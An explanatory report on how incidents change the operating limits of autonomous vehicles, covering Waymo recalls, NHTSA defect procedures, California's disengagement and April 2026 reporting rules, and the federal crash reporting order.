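# How Field Incidents Change Where and When Autonomous Systems May Operate

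## How operating limits for autonomous systems are set and changed

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person guiding each move, and the people who run it restrict the conditions in which it may do so. For a car, those conditions are roads, speeds, weather and hours. For a software agent, they are mostly tools, such as a web browser. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. The ban stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

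Engineers call the full set of such conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2020) describes an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The other is a vehicle that keeps to a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

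Real ODDs have the same parts. When Waymo sought to charge fares for driverless rides in and around San Francisco, the state's utilities commission summarised the company's ODD in CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*:

- area: San Francisco and a portion of San Mateo County
- roads: speed limits up to 65 mph
- hours: any time of day or night
- weather: bad weather included, with rain and fog named

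Some operational design domains restrict little besides location. An entry in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* covers all or parts of 26 cities in Los Angeles County, from Bell to West Hollywood, and allows operation at all hours, in all weather and at all speeds.

The designer sets the first operating limits. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises safety engineers that they may need to add restrictions if they cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they have defined. Narrowing a limit after an incident belatedly applies the same advice.

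Whether a system must keep itself within its ODD depends on who is driving. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving inside its ODD without anyone having to watch the road, so it must detect when its operating conditions no longer hold and bring the car to a safe state, for instance by stopping. At Level 2 on SAE's scale of 0 to 5, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and stays responsible. The driver must therefore notice when the road or the weather is wrong for the feature. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* explains that a Level 2 feature can work across a broad road network because the human monitors the surroundings and makes up for many of the system's limitations. Level 3 is in between, as the car drives itself on tightly bounded stretches of motorway but a person must be ready to take over. For driverless cars, draft rules from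 the California DMV require the manufacturer to name the ODD in its permit application and certify that its vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside it.

### Who can move a limit

In the United States, the company running the vehicles can change their operating limits fastest. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, and drove on at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo stopped its whole fleet from driving in the riskiest combinations of weather and road. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company says it "modified the approved scope of operation" through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The ODD is the set of conditions the designers built the system to handle, and the approved scope of operation is the part of the ODD in which the company currently lets its cars drive. The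 company can narrow that scope within a day, without new driving software and, as far as the filing shows, without anyone else's permission.

States set operating limits through permits, which in California come from two agencies. The DMV issues driverless permits for a designated area, under conditions that the operator identifies, according to the SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. To carry passengers, a company needs a second permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and it must already hold the DMV permit to get one. The DMV can expand the approved area, as it did for Waymo in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a map on file with the CPUC. It can also tighten the limits. Since April 2026, its rules have explicitly allowed it to impose limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous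 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A state can restrict autonomous vehicles only within its own borders. After the November ban, Waymo stopped using freeways in every market where it had driven on them, but Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's order covered only California. Waymo itself changed the limits in markets such as Phoenix and Miami.

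The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, oversees robotaxis mainly through its authority over safety defects. It does not set the areas where they may operate or issue city permits. Federal requirements for how a driverless car must behave on the road were still being prepared in mid-2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), so for now the agency uses much the same process for robotaxis as it does for faulty brakes.

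NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how agency staff first screen a suspected defect by placing it in a grid of severity against frequency. If the evidence is strong enough, they open a preliminary evaluation. The investigator publishes a summary of the issue, sends the manufacturer a letter demanding technical documents and records of similar incidents, and analyses the reply for signs of an unreasonable risk. If the matter is still unresolved, the case becomes an engineering analysis, which can include laboratory tests and letters to rival manufacturers. If the evidence then points to a defect and the manufacturer still has not acted, a panel of the agency's experts may review the file before NHTSA sends a letter requesting a recall.

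Formal investigations are slow. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, or 26 months in total if a case needs both, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Most cases take much less time. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall while still in talks with the agency.

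### How a recall works

A recall begins with a decision that a defect relates to safety, which legally means that it involves an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. At Waymo, the Safety Board makes this decision. In the flooded-road case, the cars stopped driving in the conditions at issue on the day of the event, 20 April 2026, and the board made its decision four days later.

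The manufacturer then has five working days to file a defect report with NHTSA. The report is named after part 573 of the federal transport regulations and must cover how and when the company found the defect, which vehicles have it, what the risk is and how the company plans to fix it. The five days start when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, so a company cannot extend the deadline by postponing its own meeting. Waymo's flood report is dated 1 May, the fifth working day after the Safety Board's decision.

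Often no fix exists yet, so the company describes an interim remedy that lowers the risk in the meantime. For a robotaxi, this is typically a narrower scope of operation. In its reply to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded the weather and map restrictions as the interim remedy, noted that the full remedy was still under development, and demanded an amended report once Waymo could describe it.

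The sequence ends with the final remedy. In a recall over freeway construction zones the following month, NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still listed a ban on freeway driving as the interim measure. By 2 July, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the new software, according to the amended version of the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

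Recalls of privately owned cars are hard to complete because many owners ignore the manufacturer's letter and no federal law requires them to bring the car in. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no other owners to notify and can reach every vehicle in about two weeks.

Companies often call these recalls voluntary, meaning that NHTSA did not order them. Waymo, for example, described the freeway recall to Fox News as a "voluntary software recall". But under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it relates to safety must notify the government and cannot just fix it privately. NHTSA can also order a recall, though only after giving the manufacturer a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety, and the Justice Department can go to court to compel one. Few cases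 get that far. When a manufacturer agrees to a recall during or after an investigation, NHTSA classifies it as an "influenced recall", and the procedure from then on is the same. The company's main discretion comes earlier, when it judges whether a series of odd events amounts to a safety defect.

A recall can be a software update that doesn't require cars to return to a workshop. In late 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers updated all of the vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before the company's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December. Waymo did not take any cars out of service or change any operating limits.

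A recall can also be filed when cars are already barred from part of their territory. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on the same day in November 2026. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no remedy for it yet, but had already taken its cars off the freeways. A recall does not itself restrict where cars may drive, so whether they were kept out of an area depends on the interim remedy.

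### From an incident to a changed limit

An event on the road leads to a changed limit through roughly eight steps: the event, its detection, a report, a review, a restriction, a fix, a test of the fix, and reopening. The order can vary, and many cases skip some steps.

To detect problems in ordinary cars, NHTSA relies heavily on the public, which sends it more than 6,000 complaints a month. A robotaxi has no private owner to complain, so reports have to come from other sources. Waymo found the first school bus event in its recall through its own monitoring, without a police citation. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, another driver filmed a Waymo car as it tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and the clip spread on social media. NHTSA also requires companies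 to report certain crashes of automated and driver assistance systems. Any system built around crashes will have more difficulty detecting a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything.

Restrictions often come before the formal report and before anyone fully understands the cause. In the freeway case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which is separate from the Safety Board, met on 19 May 2026, the day after seven cars had entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. It restricted freeway driving until engineers could find the root causes. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, new software began to reach the cars on 16 June, and freeway driving resumed on 25 June, 37 days after the restriction.

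Testing is the least documented step. In the school bus report, Waymo mentions "successful validation" but gives no details. The amended freeway report lists improvements in the new software, such as slowing down when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but gives no test results. Waymo may well have tested both fixes thoroughly, but outsiders can judge them only by what the cars do after reopening.

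An incident that goes through some or all of these steps can end in several ways. The limit may narrow, as it did for flooded roads. The company may change the software and leave the limit where it was, as with the school buses. The limit may widen, either because a restriction ends or because a regulator accepts a company's safety record as grounds for new territory. The incident may also lead to no change, the outcome outsiders are least able to count. NHTSA publishes a closing summary when it drops a formal investigation, but a company that concludes that an event revealed no safety defect files no recall report.

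Cases can be compared on four points: what was reported and to whom; who acted (the company, the state or NHTSA); which limit changed, if any; and whether the same kind of incident happened again after the fix was in place.

A fleet cannot drive into a freeway construction zone while it is kept off the freeway, so a month without such incidents is no evidence that its software has improved. Incidents have to be counted from reopening and compared with the miles driven since, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will tend to have more incidents even if each car drives as well as before. When NHTSA suspects that a recall's remedy was inadequate, it can investigate through a recall query. It opened one on Waymo's school bus recall in November 2026. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

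## California's disengagement reports and the rules of April 2026

Incidents can be compared with miles driven only if both are published. In 2014 California began requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report both in annual disengagement reports, and the trade press used the results to rank companies. In April 2026 the DMV replaced the reports with other data.

The law defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take manual control at once. For a driverless car, it meant a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. This definition appears in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing.

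Under that wording, a test driver who took over to park for lunch had nothing to report. But whether a takeover was "required" was a matter of judgment, because nobody can know what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, described the old duty more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Because the rule could be read in such different ways, companies were bound to count disengagements differently.

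Each report gave the miles driven in autonomous mode and described when, where and why disengagements happened. Companies left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as any system below Level 3.

### Test miles only

The duty to report disengagements came with the testing permit. A company that carried paying passengers under a deployment permit, the DMV's licence for commercial service, did not have to report them on those trips. The California DMV confirmed this when it released its latest figures in February 2026, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The reports therefore did not cover commercial driverless miles. According to the California State Assembly paper, Waymo's total from the start of 2023 to September 2025 was 61.5 million miles, and its cars had passengers on board for 32.3 million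 of them.

The California Legislature's 2024 bill *CA AB3061* would have made companies report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations in commercial service too, starting in July 2025. The exemption for commercial service was still in place in February 2026.

Test miles vary widely from year to year. The table combines the February 2026 release and the Assembly paper with two earlier counts, from the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024).

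| December to November | With a safety driver | Driverless | Total test miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 | 9,068,861 |
| 2023–24 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 | 4,498,066 |
| 2024–25 | at least 4.8 million | 4.2 million | over 9 million |

These totals are a poor measure of automated driving in California because they exclude a fleet's miles once the company moves it from testing to commercial service.

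The most important companies in the latest figures are Waymo, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and Nuro, whose technology Uber plans to use. The figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, a statement by the Californian advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
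| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages add up to about 4.7 million, close to the statewide total for testing with a safety driver, so they probably exclude driverless testing.

### What the rate measures

Miles per disengagement depends on how good the software is, but also on where the car drives and who is sitting in it.

Suppose a system disengages once every 10,000 miles on wide suburban roads and once every 1,000 miles in a dense city centre. A company that tests it for 90,000 suburban miles and 10,000 city miles will record 9 + 10 = 19 disengagements, or one every 5,263 miles. If the company instead tests the same car and software for 10,000 suburban miles and 90,000 city miles, it will record 1 + 90 = 91 disengagements, or one every 1,099 miles, which is almost five times the rate.

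The disengagement rate also depends on the safety driver, even on the same roads. Suppose a car does something doubtful 100 times over 100,000 miles, and 10 of those would end in a collision if nobody stepped in. A cautious driver takes over every time, which gives one disengagement per 1,000 miles. A bolder driver waits to see how each situation develops and takes over 20 times, which gives one per 5,000 miles. If the bolder driver reacts too late and the car crashes, the disengagement count may go down. A company that judged its test drivers by this rate would be rewarding the less cautious ones.

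Waymo's rate improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in the reports released in early 2019, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). It reached 29,945 miles in the year to November 2020, according to Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The 2024–25 rate was about a third lower, at 19,234 miles, although by September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The drop probably occurred because routine driving had moved to other permits, leaving safety drivers with new areas and new vehicles, rather than because the software got worse.

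In the same 2020 ranking, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement, almost as many as Waymo. Less than three years later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Small counts also vary by chance. If disengagements occur at random, Zoox's count of 20 is consistent with a true average of about 12 to 31, which means between 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement. Even the low end is well above Waymo's figure, so chance does not explain the gap, but differences in streets, drivers or counting habits might.

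Critics made most of these points years ago. Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. Claims Journal (2020) noted that the companies questioned the value of the data. The DMV warned in its February 2026 release that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog still used them to compare companies, and concluded from Nuro's 646 miles that Uber's plans were frightening.

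There is still a reasonable case for the reports. According to Claims Journal, they were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public in 2020, since federal crash reporting did not start until the following year. Disengagements are also far more common than serious crashes. Consumer Watchdog quotes an estimate by the research group RAND that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, sometimes billions, to demonstrate its safety in terms of deaths and injuries. No test fleet in California comes near that, so disengagements are useful as an earlier signal, even if a noisy one.

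Disengagement rates are most useful for comparing one company's results over time. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646 in a year, as it drove fewer miles and reported more than twice as many disengagements. The drop may reflect harder streets, stricter drivers or weaker software, and a regulator would have good reason to ask Nuro for the cause.

### No permit change on record

No disengagement figure is known to have led the DMV to change a permit. According to the California State Assembly paper, by June 2026 the department had taken action against only two manufacturers since it began authorising tests. One was Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

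The other was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Its driving system had shut itself off within the previous 2.5 seconds, after a diagnostic function wrongly flagged a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. That shutdown was arguably a disengagement in the legal sense, and would have appeared as one line in an annual report. The DMV withdrew the permit soon afterwards because of the crash, and later returned it on condition that a safety driver be in the car.

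### What replaced the reports

In its 2025 draft, the California DMV proposed expanding disengagement reporting rather than abolishing it. Companies objected collectively, arguing that test drivers often switch the system off for reasons unrelated to safety and that two other proposed reports, on system failures and immobilised vehicles, would capture the events that mattered. The DMV accepted this and said in its final account that disengagements were no longer the most meaningful measure of safety performance.

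The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 have several start dates. The four new reports became due 120 days after the rules took effect, which is 26 August if the count begins on the day of adoption. The dates below come from the testing rules. The middle column follows the Assembly paper for the four reports and the DMV's deployment rules for geofencing and restrictions.

| Measure | Applies to commercial service? | Start |
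|---|---|---|
| System failure reports | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
| Immobilised vehicle reports | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
| Hard braking reports | No, testing only | 26 August 2026 |
| Reports of miles travelled | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
| Notices of noncompliance | Yes | 1 July 2026 |
| Emergency geofencing | Yes | 1 July 2026 |
| Targeted restrictions | Yes | 28 April 2026 |

The last disengagement reports cover testing through November 2025. No report therefore seems to cover test failures in the almost nine months between then and late August 2026, except those that led to a crash that companies had to report anyway.

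The California DMV's testing rules now require a company to report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The company must report these events monthly, giving the time, the coordinates and a plain-language cause for each. It cannot leave out an event even if a simulation predicts that the event would have ended harmlessly.

In its comments on the draft, the SFMTA (2025) called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one, though it did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagements. The criticism is reasonable. If a car misreads a row of cones and heads for a closed lane, every component may be working as designed, so the company could call the error either a malfunction or a bad decision. Only a malfunction goes in the report. The cautious driver in the example above would also look much better under the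 new system, since precautionary takeovers no longer count. Whether the bold driver's 20 takeovers count depends on how the company classifies them.

**The immobilised-vehicle report** covers a driverless car that stops in an active travel lane and can't continue until someone drives it, in person or remotely, or retrieves it. The company must state how long the car stood there, who moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV previously learned of such events only from social media and the news.

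The definition may still miss many stops. On 18 December 2025, the SFMTA warned that a company might not count a car that waits 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote advice and then drives on. Two days later, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. They eventually finished their trips, so many of those stops might not have qualified. The SFMTA also objected to the word "active", because it lets companies decide which lanes count.

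**Hard braking.** During testing, a company must report any braking by the automated system that meets all of these conditions:

- the car loses at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph
- deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second
- the posted speed limit is 35 mph or higher

A car braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared slows by only 2.5 metres per second in half a second, so it has to brake for 0.6 seconds before the event counts. The DMV wanted this data partly because rear-end collisions are so common among automated-car crashes. They made up 58% of the crashes reported to it from 2018 to 2022, according to research that the Assembly paper cites.

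The speed limit condition is contentious. The DMV added it in response to comments, reasoning that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads and that reports of too many harmless events would mislead the public. San Francisco has almost no streets with a limit that high apart from its freeways, so the SFMTA expected that the city would probably produce no braking reports, even though it has the most automated driving in California. The SFMTA asked the DMV to at least include braking for pedestrians and cyclists, who can die when hit at well below 35 mph, but the final text has no such exception.

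The DMV also dropped a requirement to explain the cause of every braking event in this report, after companies said it would take too much manual work. Companies must still list what the system identified as the reason for braking, including cases where it recognised no object.

Monthly mileage for each vehicle lets readers convert every other count into a rate, and for the first time it covers commercial service under the DMV's rules. The SFMTA asked for a breakdown by county and large city, but the DMV declined without explanation. As the worked example shows, without separate mileage for easy and hard roads, incidents per mile will be hard to interpret, just as disengagement rates were.

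The three event reports, like crash reports, miss some driving errors. A driverless taxi that rolls smoothly through a closed lane appears in none of them, because no test driver takes over, nothing gets stuck and nobody brakes hard.

### Notices and emergency zones

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then demand an explanation and sensor data. (The start date given here is from the regulation. The Assembly paper gives 1 January.)

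The notice has no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. The SFMTA feared that few officers would issue notices, because the form requires a written narrative and the papers may be in a locked compartment. The SFMTA also wanted companies to report tickets from speed and red-light cameras, which the final testing rules do not require. Companies got the deadline changed so that it runs from the day they receive the notice instead of the day an officer writes it.

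Emergency geofencing is a much faster way to change where cars may go. In an emergency, a police, fire or dispatch official can send a company a message naming an area, and the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid it. The official decides how long the closure lasts, but can use this power only for an emergency.

After commenters complained that the draft went further than state law, the DMV settled on requiring companies to "issue direction" to the fleet. A company meets the deadline by sending the instruction, even if the cars take longer to leave.

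Emergency officials must also be able to reach a company's remote staff within 30 seconds. During the December power cut, one dispatcher was on hold with Waymo for 53 minutes. The SFMTA wanted companies to send the DMV monthly figures on how quickly they answered, and wanted emergency agencies to be able to see those figures on request. It also suggested that the DMV hold back expansion where the record was poor. The DMV instead relies on companies to certify that they comply.

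### Targeted restrictions

The most important change for this report is that the DMV can now impose milder measures than suspending or revoking a permit. Those were its only options under the 2018 rules, so when Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet.

The DMV can now reduce the number of vehicles in an area, ban particular places or types of road, exclude certain weather, shorten the hours, or require a person in the car. Its announcement also mentioned speed, which the regulation does not list, but the regulation's list is explicitly open-ended.

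Under its deployment rules, the California DMV must normally give a company 30 days' written notice before restricting its commercial service. It can skip the wait if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

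An open federal recall of the driving software also allows the DMV to act immediately against the recalled cars, and a company must send the DMV its defect report on the day it files with NHTSA. On a plain reading of these rules, the DMV could have pulled Waymo's recalled cars off the road in May 2026, while the company was still working on a remedy for flooded roads, but there is no sign that it did.

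None of the new testing reports has a threshold that triggers a restriction, however many immobilised cars a company reports, so the figures could end up influencing permits as little as disengagements did. To end a restriction, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules do not specify a number of test miles or an independent check.

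A company needs approval before it expands its permit by adding a new area or type of road, changing its hours, removing a restricted condition or raising its top speed by more than 15 mph.

The first prominent use of the new power was the freeway ban that, as KQED reported, the DMV imposed on Waymo in November 2026.

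## The US federal crash reporting order

California's reports cover one state, and until August 2026 they left out most commercial driving. Since 2021, a federal order has covered both test drives and paid rides nationwide, but it requires companies to report only crashes. It is called the Standing General Order (SGO) because it stays in force and applies to many companies.

NHTSA issued the order because its older data were of little use for automated cars. Under the existing early warning rules, manufacturers report some deaths and injuries every quarter, but only after someone outside the company alleges a defect. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that those reports don't identify which cars had an automated or driver assistance system.

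### What companies must report

The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, so car owners don't have to report anything under it. It named 108 companies in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, and 106 in 2026. The list in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes robotaxi and truck developers, carmakers such as Ford, and suppliers such as Nvidia.

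The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car does not have to hit anything itself. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi's operator must report the crash because the robotaxi contributed to the impact.

The system must also have been engaged during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to engage it counts too. A car at 60 mph travels half a mile in 30 seconds, so the rule covers many crashes in which a human was steering at impact. Without this window, a crash would go unreported if the system disengaged just before impact, roughly as Pony.ai's did before its 2021 crash in California.

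A company must report a crash within five calendar days if any of the following happened:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed in any of the vehicles
- any of the vehicles needed a tow (only if the reporting company's vehicle had an ADS)

Companies have nothing further to report for driver assistance systems. Companies with an ADS must also file monthly reports of milder crashes if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. For example, they must report a robotaxi scraping a bollard, but not another car bumping the robotaxi from behind and causing less than $1,000 of damage.

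The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from the car's own data, a lawsuit, a customer or a newspaper. The company must report even if it disputes the facts or has not verified them. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

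### The amendments of 2021, 2023 and 2025

NHTSA issued the original order on 29 June 2021 and amended it that August, when it also opened the online portal that companies still use to file reports. The second amendment, in April 2023, gave companies more time to report crashes in which an air bag deployed or a vehicle needed a tow but nobody was seriously hurt. The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and changed the order much more than the second did.

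| Outcome of the crash | 2021 | 2023 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day, if involved | 1 day, if involved | 5 days, if struck |
| Air bag deployment | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow, ADS | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the damage test |
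| Other Level 2 crashes | No report | No report | No report |

The third amendment also ended several requirements to file reports that added little information. Companies no longer have to send an updated report after ten days if nothing has changed, or a monthly statement that they have nothing to report. When a carmaker and a software supplier both know of the same crash, one report is generally enough.

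Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days, and said that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. By that account, the agency loses little from the longer deadline, but it now relies on companies to volunteer early news of the worst crashes.

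The damage test causes a more substantial loss, at least for anyone interested in how automated cars behave in traffic. Human drivers often run into the back of automated cars, and one possible reason is that the automated cars stop in unexpected places. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the notice renewing the order, NHTSA accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still. But it says that it still receives reports of the more serious crashes of this kind, and that after thousands of reports it has found minor bumps less likely to provide information it can act on.

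### How many reports there are

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files and charts, which it updates monthly. The most useful figures for the number of reports per year are the estimates it gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2026.

| Expected reports per year | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reports within five days | 2,810 | 3,704 |
| First reports in the following month | 2,615 | none |
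| Updates to earlier reports | 112 | 333 |
| Total | 5,537 | 4,037 |

These figures are forecasts rather than counts. NHTSA first described the Level 2 figure as a high-end estimate, but later found it consistent with the reports it had received since the 2025 amendment. The ADS figure may be too high because it is based partly on reports filed under earlier versions of the order, which covered even minor crashes.

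The totals do not show that automated systems crash more than driver assistance does. Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles, while robotaxis number in the thousands. About half of the first reports for ADS cover milder crashes that companies must report only for those vehicles. Even the five-day reports are not comparable, because a tow triggers a report for one kind of system but not the other.

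### What the counts leave out

NHTSA publishes the data on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, along with a long list of warnings. The most basic is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive.

The federal data include the number of reports each fleet files but not the miles it drives, so readers can't calculate report rates from the data alone. Suppose fleet A drives 20 million miles in a year and files 60 reports, while fleet B drives 1.5 million miles and files 12. Fleet A files five times as many reports, but its rate is 3 per million miles (60 ÷ 20), while fleet B's is 8 (12 ÷ 1.5).

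Adding mileage would not be enough to make crash rates comparable for driver assistance, because companies report only the crashes they know about. Robotaxi operators run their own vehicles, which have many sensors and constantly send back data. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and manufacturers differ greatly in how much data they receive from them. Suppose two carmakers' customers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. If the first company's cars send an alert whenever an air bag deploys, it might learn of 90 crashes. If the second has to wait for a complaint or a lawsuit, it might learn of 30. The first would then look three times as dangerous per mile only because it learned of more of its crashes. NHTSA warns that the data are not statistically representative of all crashes.

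Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, thinks this gap makes the order too lenient on companies. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second, in Philadelphia, after a month, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash information.

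Ford did not necessarily break the order, since the reporting deadline starts only when a company has notice of a crash. Consumer Reports therefore wants companies to be required to find and report crashes wherever they have the technical means to monitor their cars. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source and in any form. That reply doesn't address the main complaint, because even a broad definition of notice excludes information that a company could have collected but didn't.

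One crash can appear several times in the data, because companies file updates and because two companies may report it with different information. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same crash, but the link can fail when a company enters the vehicle identification number incorrectly or omits it. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

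The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, ran into these problems when it compared Level 4 cars, which need no driver ready to take over, with human drivers. In its letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) reported that it had to discard 25% of the unique records because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no crash. Of the remaining crashes, 78% were milder than those people typically report to police, which leaves about 17 of every 100 original records. Some of the discarded records may still be useful for spotting defects, but a headline count of SGO reports will include many minor crashes.

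A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the system's version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). The last field bears most directly on operating limits. If a car crashes in fog and its ODD includes fog, the crash suggests that the ODD is too wide or the software too weak, whereas if the ODD excludes fog, it suggests that the system failed to keep the car within its limits. The public file may contain only a note that this field is confidential.

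The narratives also matter, because the other fields are mostly categories. IIHS found that "minor damage" could mean a scratched bumper in one report and apparently a broken rear windshield in another. It asked NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole narratives, and questioned why they may hide road names when other federal crash databases include them. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA answered that federal law prevents it from releasing protected information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more of what companies had marked confidential.

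### The companies' case

Carmakers object that the order covers too much. Their main American trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), opposed renewing it in its present form and asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from it. The Alliance argued that a driver who must stay attentive remains in control, and that NHTSA would still receive consumer complaints and early warning reports. It added that a duty on this scale should come from a formal rule, after public comment, instead of an order. Level 2 features were in more than a quarter of new vehicles in the 2021 model year. By 2025, roughly half of new vehicles offered steering assistance combined with adaptive cruise control.

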